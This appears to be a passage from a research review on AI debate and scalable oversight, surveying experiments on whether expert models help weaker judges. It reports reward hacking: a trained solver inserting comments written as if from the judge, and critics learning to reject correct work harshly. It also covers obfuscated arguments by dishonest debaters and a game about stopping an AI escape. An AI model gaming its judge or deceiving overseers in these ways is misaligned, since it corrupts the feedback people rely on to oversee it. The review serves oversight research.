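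Language models have the same tendency. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) found it in eleven models that had to discover a hidden rule about sequences of three numbers by proposing sequences and learning whether each one fitted the rule. Replacing human judges with models would therefore not remove the problem.

Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method beat open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant. The experiments by Carro and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues are not such tests, because both assigned the consultant a side instead of letting it choose.

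## Do stronger experts or debate training make the judge more accurate?

Debate is useful for oversight only if it keeps working as the experts improve. Developers would probably also train the experts to win. Greater ability and training to win could each help the judge or mislead it.

There is mildly encouraging evidence from 2024 that stronger experts make the same judge more accurate. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate on questions about stories the judges could not read. Kenton and colleagues found a smaller effect, mostly on tasks where the article was hidden from the judge. The later GSM8K experiments showed no such effect.

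A judge can be too weak to use what it reads. In Jiang and colleagues' mathematical model, a judge is guaranteed to gain from two experts only if at least one is more capable than the judge. They also assume that the judge's chance of picking the right expert falls to 50% as its ability falls to zero. NYU's Alignment Research Group pointed to signs of this in 2024. Llama 2 70B did no better than chance when judging debates about hidden stories, and GPT-3.5 did only slightly better. The group suspected that the cause was the judges' low absolute ability, especially with long texts, rather than the gap in ability between them and the debaters.

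### A gap of 400 points

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight changes with the capability gap between an overseer and the model it oversees. They treated oversight as a contest between the two and tested four games, one of which was debate. In the others, the overseer had to find a secret killer among the players, spot a flaw planted in a program, or stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story.

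Engels and colleagues measured general ability by Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. A model rated 400 points above another should win about 91% of these comparisons. They also gave each model two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent, based on how often it won. They fitted lines relating these game ratings to general ability. The full fitted curve is flat for models too weak to play, then rises, and is flat again once more ability no longer helps.

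In the debate game, the judge was the overseer and won by picking the right side after three rounds. The judge's rating rose with its general ability on three of four sets of questions, while the debaters' ratings stayed roughly constant, as we would expect if a better liar also faces a better opponent. Over the range tested, the judge's success depended on its own ability and hardly at all on the debaters. However, these ratings don't separate what a judge already knew from what it learned by reading the debate.

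Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate how often *nested oversight* succeeds, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities at each step. For example, if two steps each succeed 72% of the time, both succeed about 52% of the time. With the best number of steps and a total gap of 400 points, they estimated the following.

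| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the killer | 13.5% |
| Finding planted flaws in code | 10.0% |
| Preventing an escape | 9.4% |

Debate has a much higher win rate than the other games mainly because a judge that guesses wins half the time, while an overseer acting at random in the other games almost never wins. Debate's 51.7% is therefore close to the win rate expected with no oversight.

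The estimate is also an extrapolation, since the models in the debate game spanned only 274 points, from Llama 3.2 3B to a version of GPT-4o. Each set had only 20 questions. There is also no unaided baseline, so the estimate doesn't show whether a judge 400 points below the experts would answer questions better with a debate than without one.

### Training debaters to win

Training changes how experts argue as well as how capable they are. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained Llama 3 8B to debate questions about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts from earlier debates, was probably the better reasoner, so the debaters' only advantage was having the story.

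In *self-play*, a model practises against copies of itself. At each turn, the debater wrote two alternative speeches, and the researchers played out the debate from both. A speech's reward, *r*, was the judge's average confidence in the debater's side at the end. Training then pushed the model to prefer the first speech over the second with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂)))

If one speech led to 70% confidence and the other to 50%, the target was to prefer the first 80% of the time. The reward did not depend on which answer was correct.

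With training, the debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training a consultant also made it more convincing, but didn't make the judge more accurate.

After training, the debater quoted 96% more words in its speeches. The consultant seemed to quote less, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech repeated ones from its first. The consultant's skills were also more specific to one judge. Across versions of the debater, success with the trained judge correlated at 0.98 with success with an untrained GPT-4o, compared with 0.51 for consultants.

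This suggests that practising against an opponent teaches a model to give better evidence, but the judge seems to make little use of the opponent's replies. Averaged over the stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time with debate, 68% with a single consultant, and 75% with *double consultancy*, where it read side by side the arguments of two consultants who had never seen each other's. Double consultancy therefore achieved seven of the nine points that debate gained over a single consultant.

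In an earlier experiment, NYU's Alignment Research Group created 16 debaters of varying skill. As in Khan and colleagues' study, the judge was more accurate when the debaters were better, but accuracy rose almost identically in double consultancy. Each debater gave only one speech, so rebuttals could not have caused the trend. The group still expected interaction to matter in longer debates or with more capable models.

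The 4-point gain is evidence that training can get more facts out of an expert. Like the other gains on hidden stories, it provides little evidence about whether a judge can follow better reasoning.

### Training a solver against a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate training with nothing hidden from the judge. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a judge model instead of a person rates the answers. This can lead to *reward hacking*, in which the model being trained learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its ratings rise while its answers get worse.

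One model, in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved AIME-like mathematics problems as Alice and criticised the solutions as Bob. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers never trained. They sampled eight verdicts on each solution. If six accepted it, Alice's reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The baseline had no Bob, so the judge read only Alice's solution. A third version rewarded Alice for matching the known answer, to show what training could achieve with a perfect judge.

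They measured reward hacking by the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth. With TP and FP for right and wrong solutions accepted, and TN and FN for wrong and right solutions rejected, it is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses scores about 0. To see why this measure is useful, suppose Alice gets 70 of 100 problems right both before and after learning to sound more convincing.

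| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted (of 70) | 63 | 68 |
| Wrong solutions accepted (of 30) | 9 | 24 |
| Alice's average reward | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Judge's MCC | 0.61 | 0.29 |

Alice's reward has risen by 20 points without any improvement in her mathematics, and the fall in MCC reveals it.

In the baseline, MCC fell steadily. Alice's accuracy on new problems rose at first, then declined while her reward kept rising. She learned to write comments as if they came from the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained them. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob's critiques, MCC stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

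| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on known answers, a gain of only 2 percentage points. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues consider the stability more important. On tasks without known answers, developers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they can't stop training then.

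They estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but say this is overconfident because they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent. Training speed may also confound the comparison. They trained the debaters at a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice as a solver. Slower training might itself delay reward hacking. A baseline trained equally slowly would show how much of the stability came from Bob, although slower training alone wouldn't obviously explain the higher peak.

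The gap between judge and expert was also modest. Flash Lite, the judge, solved 66.7% of the new problems by itself, and Alice's peak accuracy was 8 points higher.

To test a weaker judge, the researchers turned off its step-by-step reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts then deteriorated fastest with no critique, more slowly with one, and slowest when Alice could also reply to Bob. When she could reply, Alice became nearly as accurate as she had with the normal judge and a critique. The reply gave no advantage with the normal judge, and rebuttals had also made no difference to Elasky and colleagues' judges. Extra rounds may therefore matter more when the judge is weaker, although Bob often convinced the weakened judge by inventing errors.

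### When the critic exploits the judge

Adding a critic also gives a second player a reason to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs with no length limit on critiques, Bob learned to write long ones that won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that Alice's accuracy collapsed in these runs. The results above depend on limits of 50 to 150 words, which may also stop Bob from explaining a subtle error.

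Even with the limits, Bob rarely conceded late in training that a solution was right. One prompt told Bob to be honest and confirm correct solutions, and another told Bob to present the strongest case against Alice. Training taught Bob to find fault under both prompts, because Bob received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution.

Another team ran a similar experiment in 2026, with a less reassuring result. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to propose and criticise solutions to competition mathematics problems, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The proposer's accuracy rose. It ended higher than when the judge read only the solution, but lower than when training used known answers. In the four-turn version, however, the judge's verdicts got much worse. The critic had learned to condemn solutions harshly whether or not they contained an error, and the judge increasingly rejected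 correct ones.

When the same team used a judge as capable as the debaters, this happened more slowly, and the proposer's accuracy no longer differed clearly between training methods. The published comparison used a single random seed, so the differences between methods could partly be due to chance.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems before training, and that the other team had limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. Their own model had more to learn. But they agree with the other team about the main danger, which is that a debater will learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts it.

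A critic that can recognise a wrong solution may still struggle to convince a weaker judge that it is wrong. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used the known answers to train Bob in two ways. When they rewarded Bob's own verdicts on Alice's solutions, Bob learned to classify them reasonably well. Bob improved only slowly when they instead rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. They suggest this was because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change.

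### Does the critic need training?

In theory, Alice and Bob should improve together, because a fixed critic has blind spots that Alice can learn to exploit. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found some support for this in preliminary runs, where using an untrained critic worked no better than using none.

The research group Arcadia Alignment got a different result in 2026 by simulating training, which takes less compute than actual training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged every solution-critique pair. The researchers then favoured the solutions that the judge rated highest and, separately, the critiques that lowered those ratings most. This let them improve either the solver or the critic without changing the other.

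On programming problems, favouring solutions the judge rated highly made the chosen solutions less accurate. Adding an ordinary critic removed this effect. On programming problems and ARC-AGI puzzles, adding the critic also helped more than letting the solver reason for longer. But favouring the strongest critiques made no detectable difference to accuracy in any of the three subjects tested.

Arcadia Alignment does not consider this settled. The main analysis used only 28 questions, and the estimates became noisier with stricter selection of critiques. Also, unlike reinforcement learning, selecting from 50 attempts can't teach a solver a trick that works on every question. A fixed critic's blind spots might matter only after the solver has trained enough to find them.

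### Better judges, better experts and safer rewards

These experiments measure different kinds of success: whether the judge gives more accurate verdicts after reading the experts, whether the expert's own answers improve even without a debate, and whether the expert exploits the reward less, so that the judge's verdicts stay reliable as the expert learns which arguments persuade the judge.

| Experiment | Judge's accuracy | Expert's accuracy | Exploitation of the judge |
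|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues, hidden stories | Up 4 points during training | Not measured, since debaters defended assigned answers | Consultants' skills transferred less well to a new judge than debaters' did |
| Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, mathematics | Stable for longer than without a critic | Peak 2 points higher than without a critic | Less, with short critiques |
| Qwen3 with a Llama judge, mathematics | Fell sharply in the four-turn version | Rose | Critic learned to exploit the judge |
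| Arcadia Alignment, programming | Not the main measure | Higher with a critic | Less with a critic |

The Qwen expert could improve while its judge got worse because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem, so it depends on whether right solutions get more reward than wrong ones. Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are right, and a harsh critic leads the judge to accept only 30% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The judge gives the correct verdict on 24 + 18 = 42 solutions, which is worse than a coin toss. But right solutions get three times as much reward on average as wrong ones, so training still favors right answers.

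Debate that doesn't help a judge at test time could still be useful in training. Before training, the solver hasn't learned to exploit the judge, so a critic may have little to correct. The critic becomes useful later, when it reduces the reward the solver gets from exploiting the judge. If the solver then learns to avoid the errors a critic would expose, the critic's objections may again do nothing to improve the judge's verdicts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton plan to discard the debate after training and keep only Alice's first answer. They don't mind if Bob lies, as long as that answer is correct and aligned.

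A gain at test time can also disappear in training. Suppose a judge and critic correctly assess 90% of a model's solutions but accept anything written in a certain style. If only 1% of the solutions use that style, the problem will barely affect the test results. But training will reward the style whenever it appears, until most solutions use it. The comments in the judge's voice spread through Alice's solutions in this way.

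Elasky and colleagues' results may also not hold when the critic is rewarded for the judge's rejections. Their judges became more accurate mostly by following critics that were free to agree with a correct solution and usually did. Bob stopped usually agreeing with correct solutions when it was trained with that reward. A judge that still followed such a critic would reject more and more correct solutions, as the Llama judge did.

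Elasky and colleagues suggest rewarding critics for objections the judge can test, such as an input that makes a program fail, rather than simply for disagreeing. They also suggest checking that the critic is better than the judge on a small set of labelled answers before using debate. Developers would have to repeat this check during training, because the critic's honesty and the solver's mistakes can both change. For work such as open-ended research, developers may have few reliable labels to check against.

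## Why do null and negative results occur?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why an expert's reasoning may fail to help a judge or may make it less accurate, and more than one may apply to the same experiment. An explanation has direct support if researchers changed only the supposed cause and got a different result. Several of the explanations below have not been tested this way and rely on comparisons between experiments that differed in many ways.

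### A judge with little to gain

An expert can add little if the judge already knows most of the answers or is as capable as the expert. If this explains the null results, the benefit should shrink with a stronger judge and grow with a weaker one.

Expert reasoning may help less when the judge can already do well without it, and two teams have tested this directly. Elasky and colleagues found that most of the benefit of a critic disappeared when they used a stronger judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that, in debate training, the solver's reply to its critic helped only when they had restricted the judge's reasoning. The high starting accuracy of the proprietary models in Carro and colleagues' experiments is also consistent with this explanation.

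But some judges didn't improve even though they had plenty of room to. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse after reading debates than it did alone. Jiang and colleagues' judges got most questions wrong alone, yet after a debate they were no better than chance at choosing between the two experts.

Having little room for improvement also can't make a judge less accurate. A judge that is usually right has many correct answers it could change to wrong ones, but something else must cause it to change them.

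### A judge too weak to check the reasoning

Other judges may be too weak to use what they read. The June version of *When does debate help a weak judge* concludes that debate beats consultancy only if the judge is above a capability threshold. Both explanations can be true, and debate would then help judges of middling ability most.

It is unclear what the threshold measures. On programming problems, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B gained nothing from debate, even though they were better than Qwen3.5-35B at checking solutions without help. They were worse at solving the problems, so the threshold might depend on solving ability, but Gemini 3 Flash gained a lot on puzzles it could rarely solve. The ability to follow an objection might matter more than the ability to check or solve problems, but nobody has measured it separately.

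Kenton and colleagues read logic debates that the judge had decided wrongly and found that it had often failed to use a correct refutation. Training can reduce this problem, since GPT-3.5 benefited from debates only after researchers fine-tuned it to judge them.

### Rejecting a solution without finding its flaw

A judge can also reject a bad solution for the wrong reason. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected correct and flawed solutions in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and Lojban. Experts checked the solutions and described or located the errors in most of the flawed ones. Eight models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Opus 4, then had to say whether each solution was correct and, if it was flawed, identify the error the expert had marked. Another model decided whether their description of the error matched the expert's.

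The table gives the best score on each task. F1 treats "correct" as the class to detect.

| What the model read | Verdict (F1) | Errors identified |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 0.94 | 80% |
| Answers to graduate science questions | 0.80 | 69% |
| Answers to questions that require a theorem | 0.87 | 87% |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 0.97 | 77% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for a wrong reason | | 40% |

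The two columns use different measures, so the difference between them means little. On the science questions, where half the solutions were correct, accepting every solution would score 0.67. The differences between models are more informative. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at judging whether the science solutions were correct, but worse at identifying the errors.

In the last row, each argument had the right conclusion about whether a program worked but a faulty explanation. The best model found the fault 40% of the time. Recchia and colleagues suggest that models find flaws more easily when the final answer is also wrong. Human experts agreed with the reference description of the fault only 26% of the time, so some of these faults may be ambiguous.

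If a judge rejects solutions mainly because their conclusions look wrong, an expert's refutation will not help it much on problems where it cannot tell whether the answer is plausible. This is an inference, since the models in *FindTheFlaws* worked without experts. But the paper's results show that an accurate verdict is weak evidence that the judge followed the reasoning.

### Checking only some of the claims

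An experiment from 2026 found that letting a judge check a few facts can make it perform worse. The experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-length descriptions of three fictional continents, and then wrote 106 questions that required combining several facts about them. One question was whether a blockade had ultimately strengthened or weakened one state's economy relative to its rival's.

Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B with access to the description argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge, either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, saw only the debate. It could ask another copy of the 70B model, called the oracle, whether the description supported a claim. The oracle had to answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". With three debates per question, each percentage in the table is based on 318 debates, except the one for 20 questions, which is based on 39.

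| Questions the judge could ask | Wrong verdicts, 70B judge | Wrong verdicts, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | |

With one question, the number of debates the 70B judge got wrong rose from about 6 to 28, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The increases for the 8B judge are less certain.

The experimenter then read debates that the judge had got right without questions but wrong with them. About 60% of the 70B judge's new errors began with a wrong or misleading answer from the oracle. In one case, the judge asked whether a state had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description mentioned the payment but no dispute, so the answer should have been "not addressed". The oracle answered "no", which made the honest debater look unreliable.

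About 80% of the 8B judge's new errors had a different cause. The judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, got a "yes", and concluded that this debater had the better case. A more accurate oracle would not have prevented these errors. To choose a useful question, the judge must know which claims the conclusion depends on, and that knowledge is part of the skill it lacks. Recchia and colleagues saw a similar failure in *Confirmation Bias*, where people who researched GPT-4's answers online became more confident even in the wrong ones.

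In Khan and colleagues' study, quotations checked by a program did help the judges. The program only compared words with the story, so it couldn't misread a paraphrase the way the oracle did, and it checked every quotation, not just the few a judge chose.

The 2026 experiment is direct evidence that partial checking can do harm, but only for these judges and this oracle. The 70B judge was right 98% of the time without seeing the description or asking anything, so the false answers may have been easy to recognise. The experiment also didn't test how often the judge would have chosen correctly without a debate.

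### False arguments that convince

A judge can understand a false argument and still believe it. If false arguments are as persuasive as true ones, a judge should agree with experts equally often whether the experts are right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues found this pattern of agreement in open consultancy, where the consultant defended the answer it had chosen.

By contrast, Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues both found that debaters were more persuasive when defending the right answer. The results could differ because models argue better for their own mistakes than for falsehoods they are assigned, or because they make those mistakes on harder questions. No experiment has separated these two explanations.

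*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion more directly by changing how one side argued. The debates were about four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The human judges had not read the story.

The researchers then rewrote the arguments and rebuttals of either the true side or the false side in one of four ways. They made them longer, added jargon, included logical fallacies, or kept returning to the first information presented. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

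Rewriting one side moved verdicts towards it by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). For example, if people would normally choose the true side 55% of the time, they would choose it about 64% of the time when that side was rewritten in one of these styles and about 46% when the other side was. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7 to 11 points, and none was statistically significant on its own.

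The average effect of such rewriting is probably smaller, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the new style changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges. They also rewrote only one side at a time, and the effects might partly cancel out if training taught both debaters the same tricks.

People who correctly said which side had used a manipulative style chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the style may have protected them. But they answered the question about style after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side manipulative because they already disbelieved it.

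### Order, length and model family

Liu and colleagues also report that people were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This is weaker evidence of a bias toward the first speaker than it looks, because the true side always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. The stories where it spoke first may have been easier.

Carro and colleagues judged the same debates in both orders, which avoids this problem. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the true side came first and 42.4% when it came second. A simple model shows how much harm this did. Suppose the judge picks the first speaker regardless of the arguments in a share *b* of debates, and is otherwise right with probability *a*. Its accuracy is then

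- b + (1 − b)a when the true side comes first
- (1 − b)a when it comes second

The difference between the two gives b = 0.41, and a is then 0.72. Without its preference for the first speaker, Llama-3.1-8B would have been right about 72% of the time after a debate, close to the 74% it scored before. Speaking order can explain nearly all of its decline. For Gemma-3-4B, the same calculation gives 46%, far below the 72% it scored before the debate, so something else must have lowered its accuracy as well.

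Direct evidence also supports length as an explanation, because a word limit stopped the critic trained by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues from exploiting the judge's preference for long text.

The 2024 experiments on school mathematics suggested that some judges also favour models from their own family. This can distort comparisons between debaters, but it explains few of the null results. Most experiments used two copies of the same model as debaters, so a preference for that model would not favour either side.

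### A flaw that neither side can find

In the cases discussed so far, someone in the debate could usually have identified the mistake. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters know that a conclusion is wrong but neither can find the faulty step.

Suppose a debater claims that 2,047 is prime because it has no prime factor from 2 to 15, none from 16 to 30 and none from 31 to 45. The opponent can refute the second claim by pointing out that 23 divides 2,047. Now suppose the number is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number built for cryptography. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but there is no known fast way to find its factors. If a dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it, the opponent knows that at least one claim is false but can't tell which.

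The opponent could instead give the judge a proof that the quick test works. But the dishonest debater can reply that the proof must contain a hard-to-find mistake. The judge now faces two long arguments and two vague objections. Checking steps at random hardly helps, because if one of 1,000 steps is false, checking 20 finds it only 2% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble in practice, because an honest debater could explain why finding factors is harder than following the proof. They were more worried about debates they had people hold on physics problems, such as how an iceberg or a ball on a string would move. In those debates, dishonest debaters could build arguments that looked just like honest ones.

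To support a false answer, the debater picks many claims that would support it, each with about a 50% chance of being true. With ten such claims, about five will be false, and the debater can use them to support almost anything. Neither side knows which ones are false. An honest argument can be just as long, and Barnes and Christiano found that judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about individual steps to side with it.

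These human debates show that obfuscation can happen, but it probably explains few of the null results with language models. The models' debates were mostly short, and in the logic debates the honest side had often found the flaw. Obfuscation is more likely on harder tasks with longer arguments. Michael and colleagues similarly warn that on some questions both sides' best arguments may be too complex for the judge, leading to a stalemate.

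### Estimating where the flaw is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. The *prover*, Alice, answers the question and splits her argument into smaller claims. The *estimator*, Bob, estimates the probability that each claim is true. Alice chooses one claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits that claim in the same way, and they repeat this until a human can judge what remains. Alice gains if she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses if she is wrong, and larger errors count for more.

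Suppose Alice says that a huge number has no factors in any of four ranges. Both debaters know that exactly one of these claims is false, but not which. Bob can say so, which gives each claim a 75% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 75% is too low, she gains 0.25 if the claim is true and loses 0.75 if it is false. Her expected gain is

0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0

Alice can't benefit from a flaw she can't find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that, whatever strategy a dishonest Alice uses, some Bob with comparable computing power can keep her average gain close to zero.

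An honest Alice is sure to win only if she also knows the right answer to every smaller claim and her argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε when we replace the true answers to the smaller claims with answers that are each wrong with probability at most ε.

For example, suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion follows the majority. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. In a proof with 100 essential steps, one wrong step is enough to make the conclusion fail. If exactly one step is wrong and every step is equally likely to be the wrong one, each has a 1% chance of error but the conclusion fails every time, so ρ is 100.

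The method requires more computation when arguments are less stable. With *d* levels of splitting, an honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1). For five levels, that is 1/64 if ρ is 2 and 1/4,096 if ρ is 4. Bob needs more computation to keep a dishonest Alice's gains below such small amounts. The bound on Bob's computation also grows more than eightfold with each extra claim per split, so Alice can use only a few claims in each split.

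The protocol rejects arguments that are too unstable, even correct ones. Obfuscation then no longer helps a debater defend falsehoods, but some truths become impossible to defend. (The first version of the proof had an error in its definition of stability, which three of its authors corrected in 2026.) In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute listed stability among the assumptions that still need support before developers can rely on debate for safety.

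*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first attempt to train models this way, using Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and questions about QuALITY stories. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 60% with no clear upward trend, and the prover hardly changed. In a sample debate, the smaller claims had little to do with the original one, and the estimator put nearly every probability close to 50% even though it could read the story.

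Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models learn through training. But models that can't split a claim sensibly can't play the game as intended. The experiment also contained no deliberately hidden flaws, so whether the method prevents obfuscation in practice remains untested.

### Mistakes that judge and expert share

If a judge tends to make the same mistakes as the expert, it will approve many of the expert's wrong answers. Suppose an expert gets 20 four-option questions wrong. A judge that errs on 30% of them, choosing at random among the wrong options, would choose the same wrong answer as the expert on only about 2 of the 20. A judge that tends to make the expert's mistakes might do so on 12.

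*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used one model's answers (the judge's) as the key for marking another's. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistake. The overrating was larger for models from the judge's own company or family. Judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked correct answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves.

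A weak judge therefore approves mistakes it shares with a stronger expert and rejects correct answers it would have missed. The second error is consistent with the behaviour of Opus 4.5, which rejected many correct puzzle solutions until it read an expert's defence. However, the 2025 study compared only answers, so it doesn't show how much an expert's explanation would reduce either error.

Choosing a judge from another company may not be enough to avoid shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, specialised models at grading against a rubric. Their errors were correlated across both companies and types of model, and remained so when the researchers used each company's more expensive models. The researchers couldn't determine why. The judges may share assumptions from training or read the rubric too literally, or the human graders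 may disagree with one another, in which case some of the apparent errors would reflect doubtful human labels.

Shared mistakes could explain why Kenton and colleagues' judges did worse when a consultant defended its own wrong answer than when it defended one it was assigned. They could also explain why Elasky and colleagues' critics mostly erred by missing flaws, since each critic was a copy of the model whose work it reviewed. Both explanations are inferences, and a direct test would keep the expert the same and compare equally capable judges from the expert's model family and from others. Shared mistakes are a poor explanation for failures in two-sided debates, where one expert always defends the right answer.

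### Faulty questions and reluctant debaters

Sometimes the judge's answer is correct but is marked wrong because the answer key has an error. Elasky and Nakasako found direct evidence of this when they repaired their programming test and their judges scored much higher.

The problem is worst on hard questions, because researchers often select questions that models get wrong, which include faulty ones. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues chose medical questions this way. After review, they considered only 222 of the 319 medical solutions and 120 of the 192 sets of Lojban solutions reliable enough to use.

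Random labelling errors make a real benefit look smaller. If a share *e* of two-option labels is wrong, a judge whose true accuracy is A appears to score

e + (1 − 2e)A

If 10% of labels were wrong at random, a true gain of 10 points would look like 8. When fewer than half the labels are wrong, a gain can look like a loss only if the errors are related to what the experts say. This can happen when a critic correctly attacks a step in a mathematics solution that researchers grade only by its final answer.

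Debaters may also refuse to argue for falsehoods or do it badly. Engels and colleagues note that their debate game assumes both sides argue in earnest, and Adhikari and Lapata say their method depends on models following the rules of debate. But as in the abandoned experiments on code, reluctant debaters cast doubt on positive results more than they explain null ones. They can still hide an advantage of debate over assigned consultancy, as GPT-4 probably did in the experiments by Michael and colleagues.
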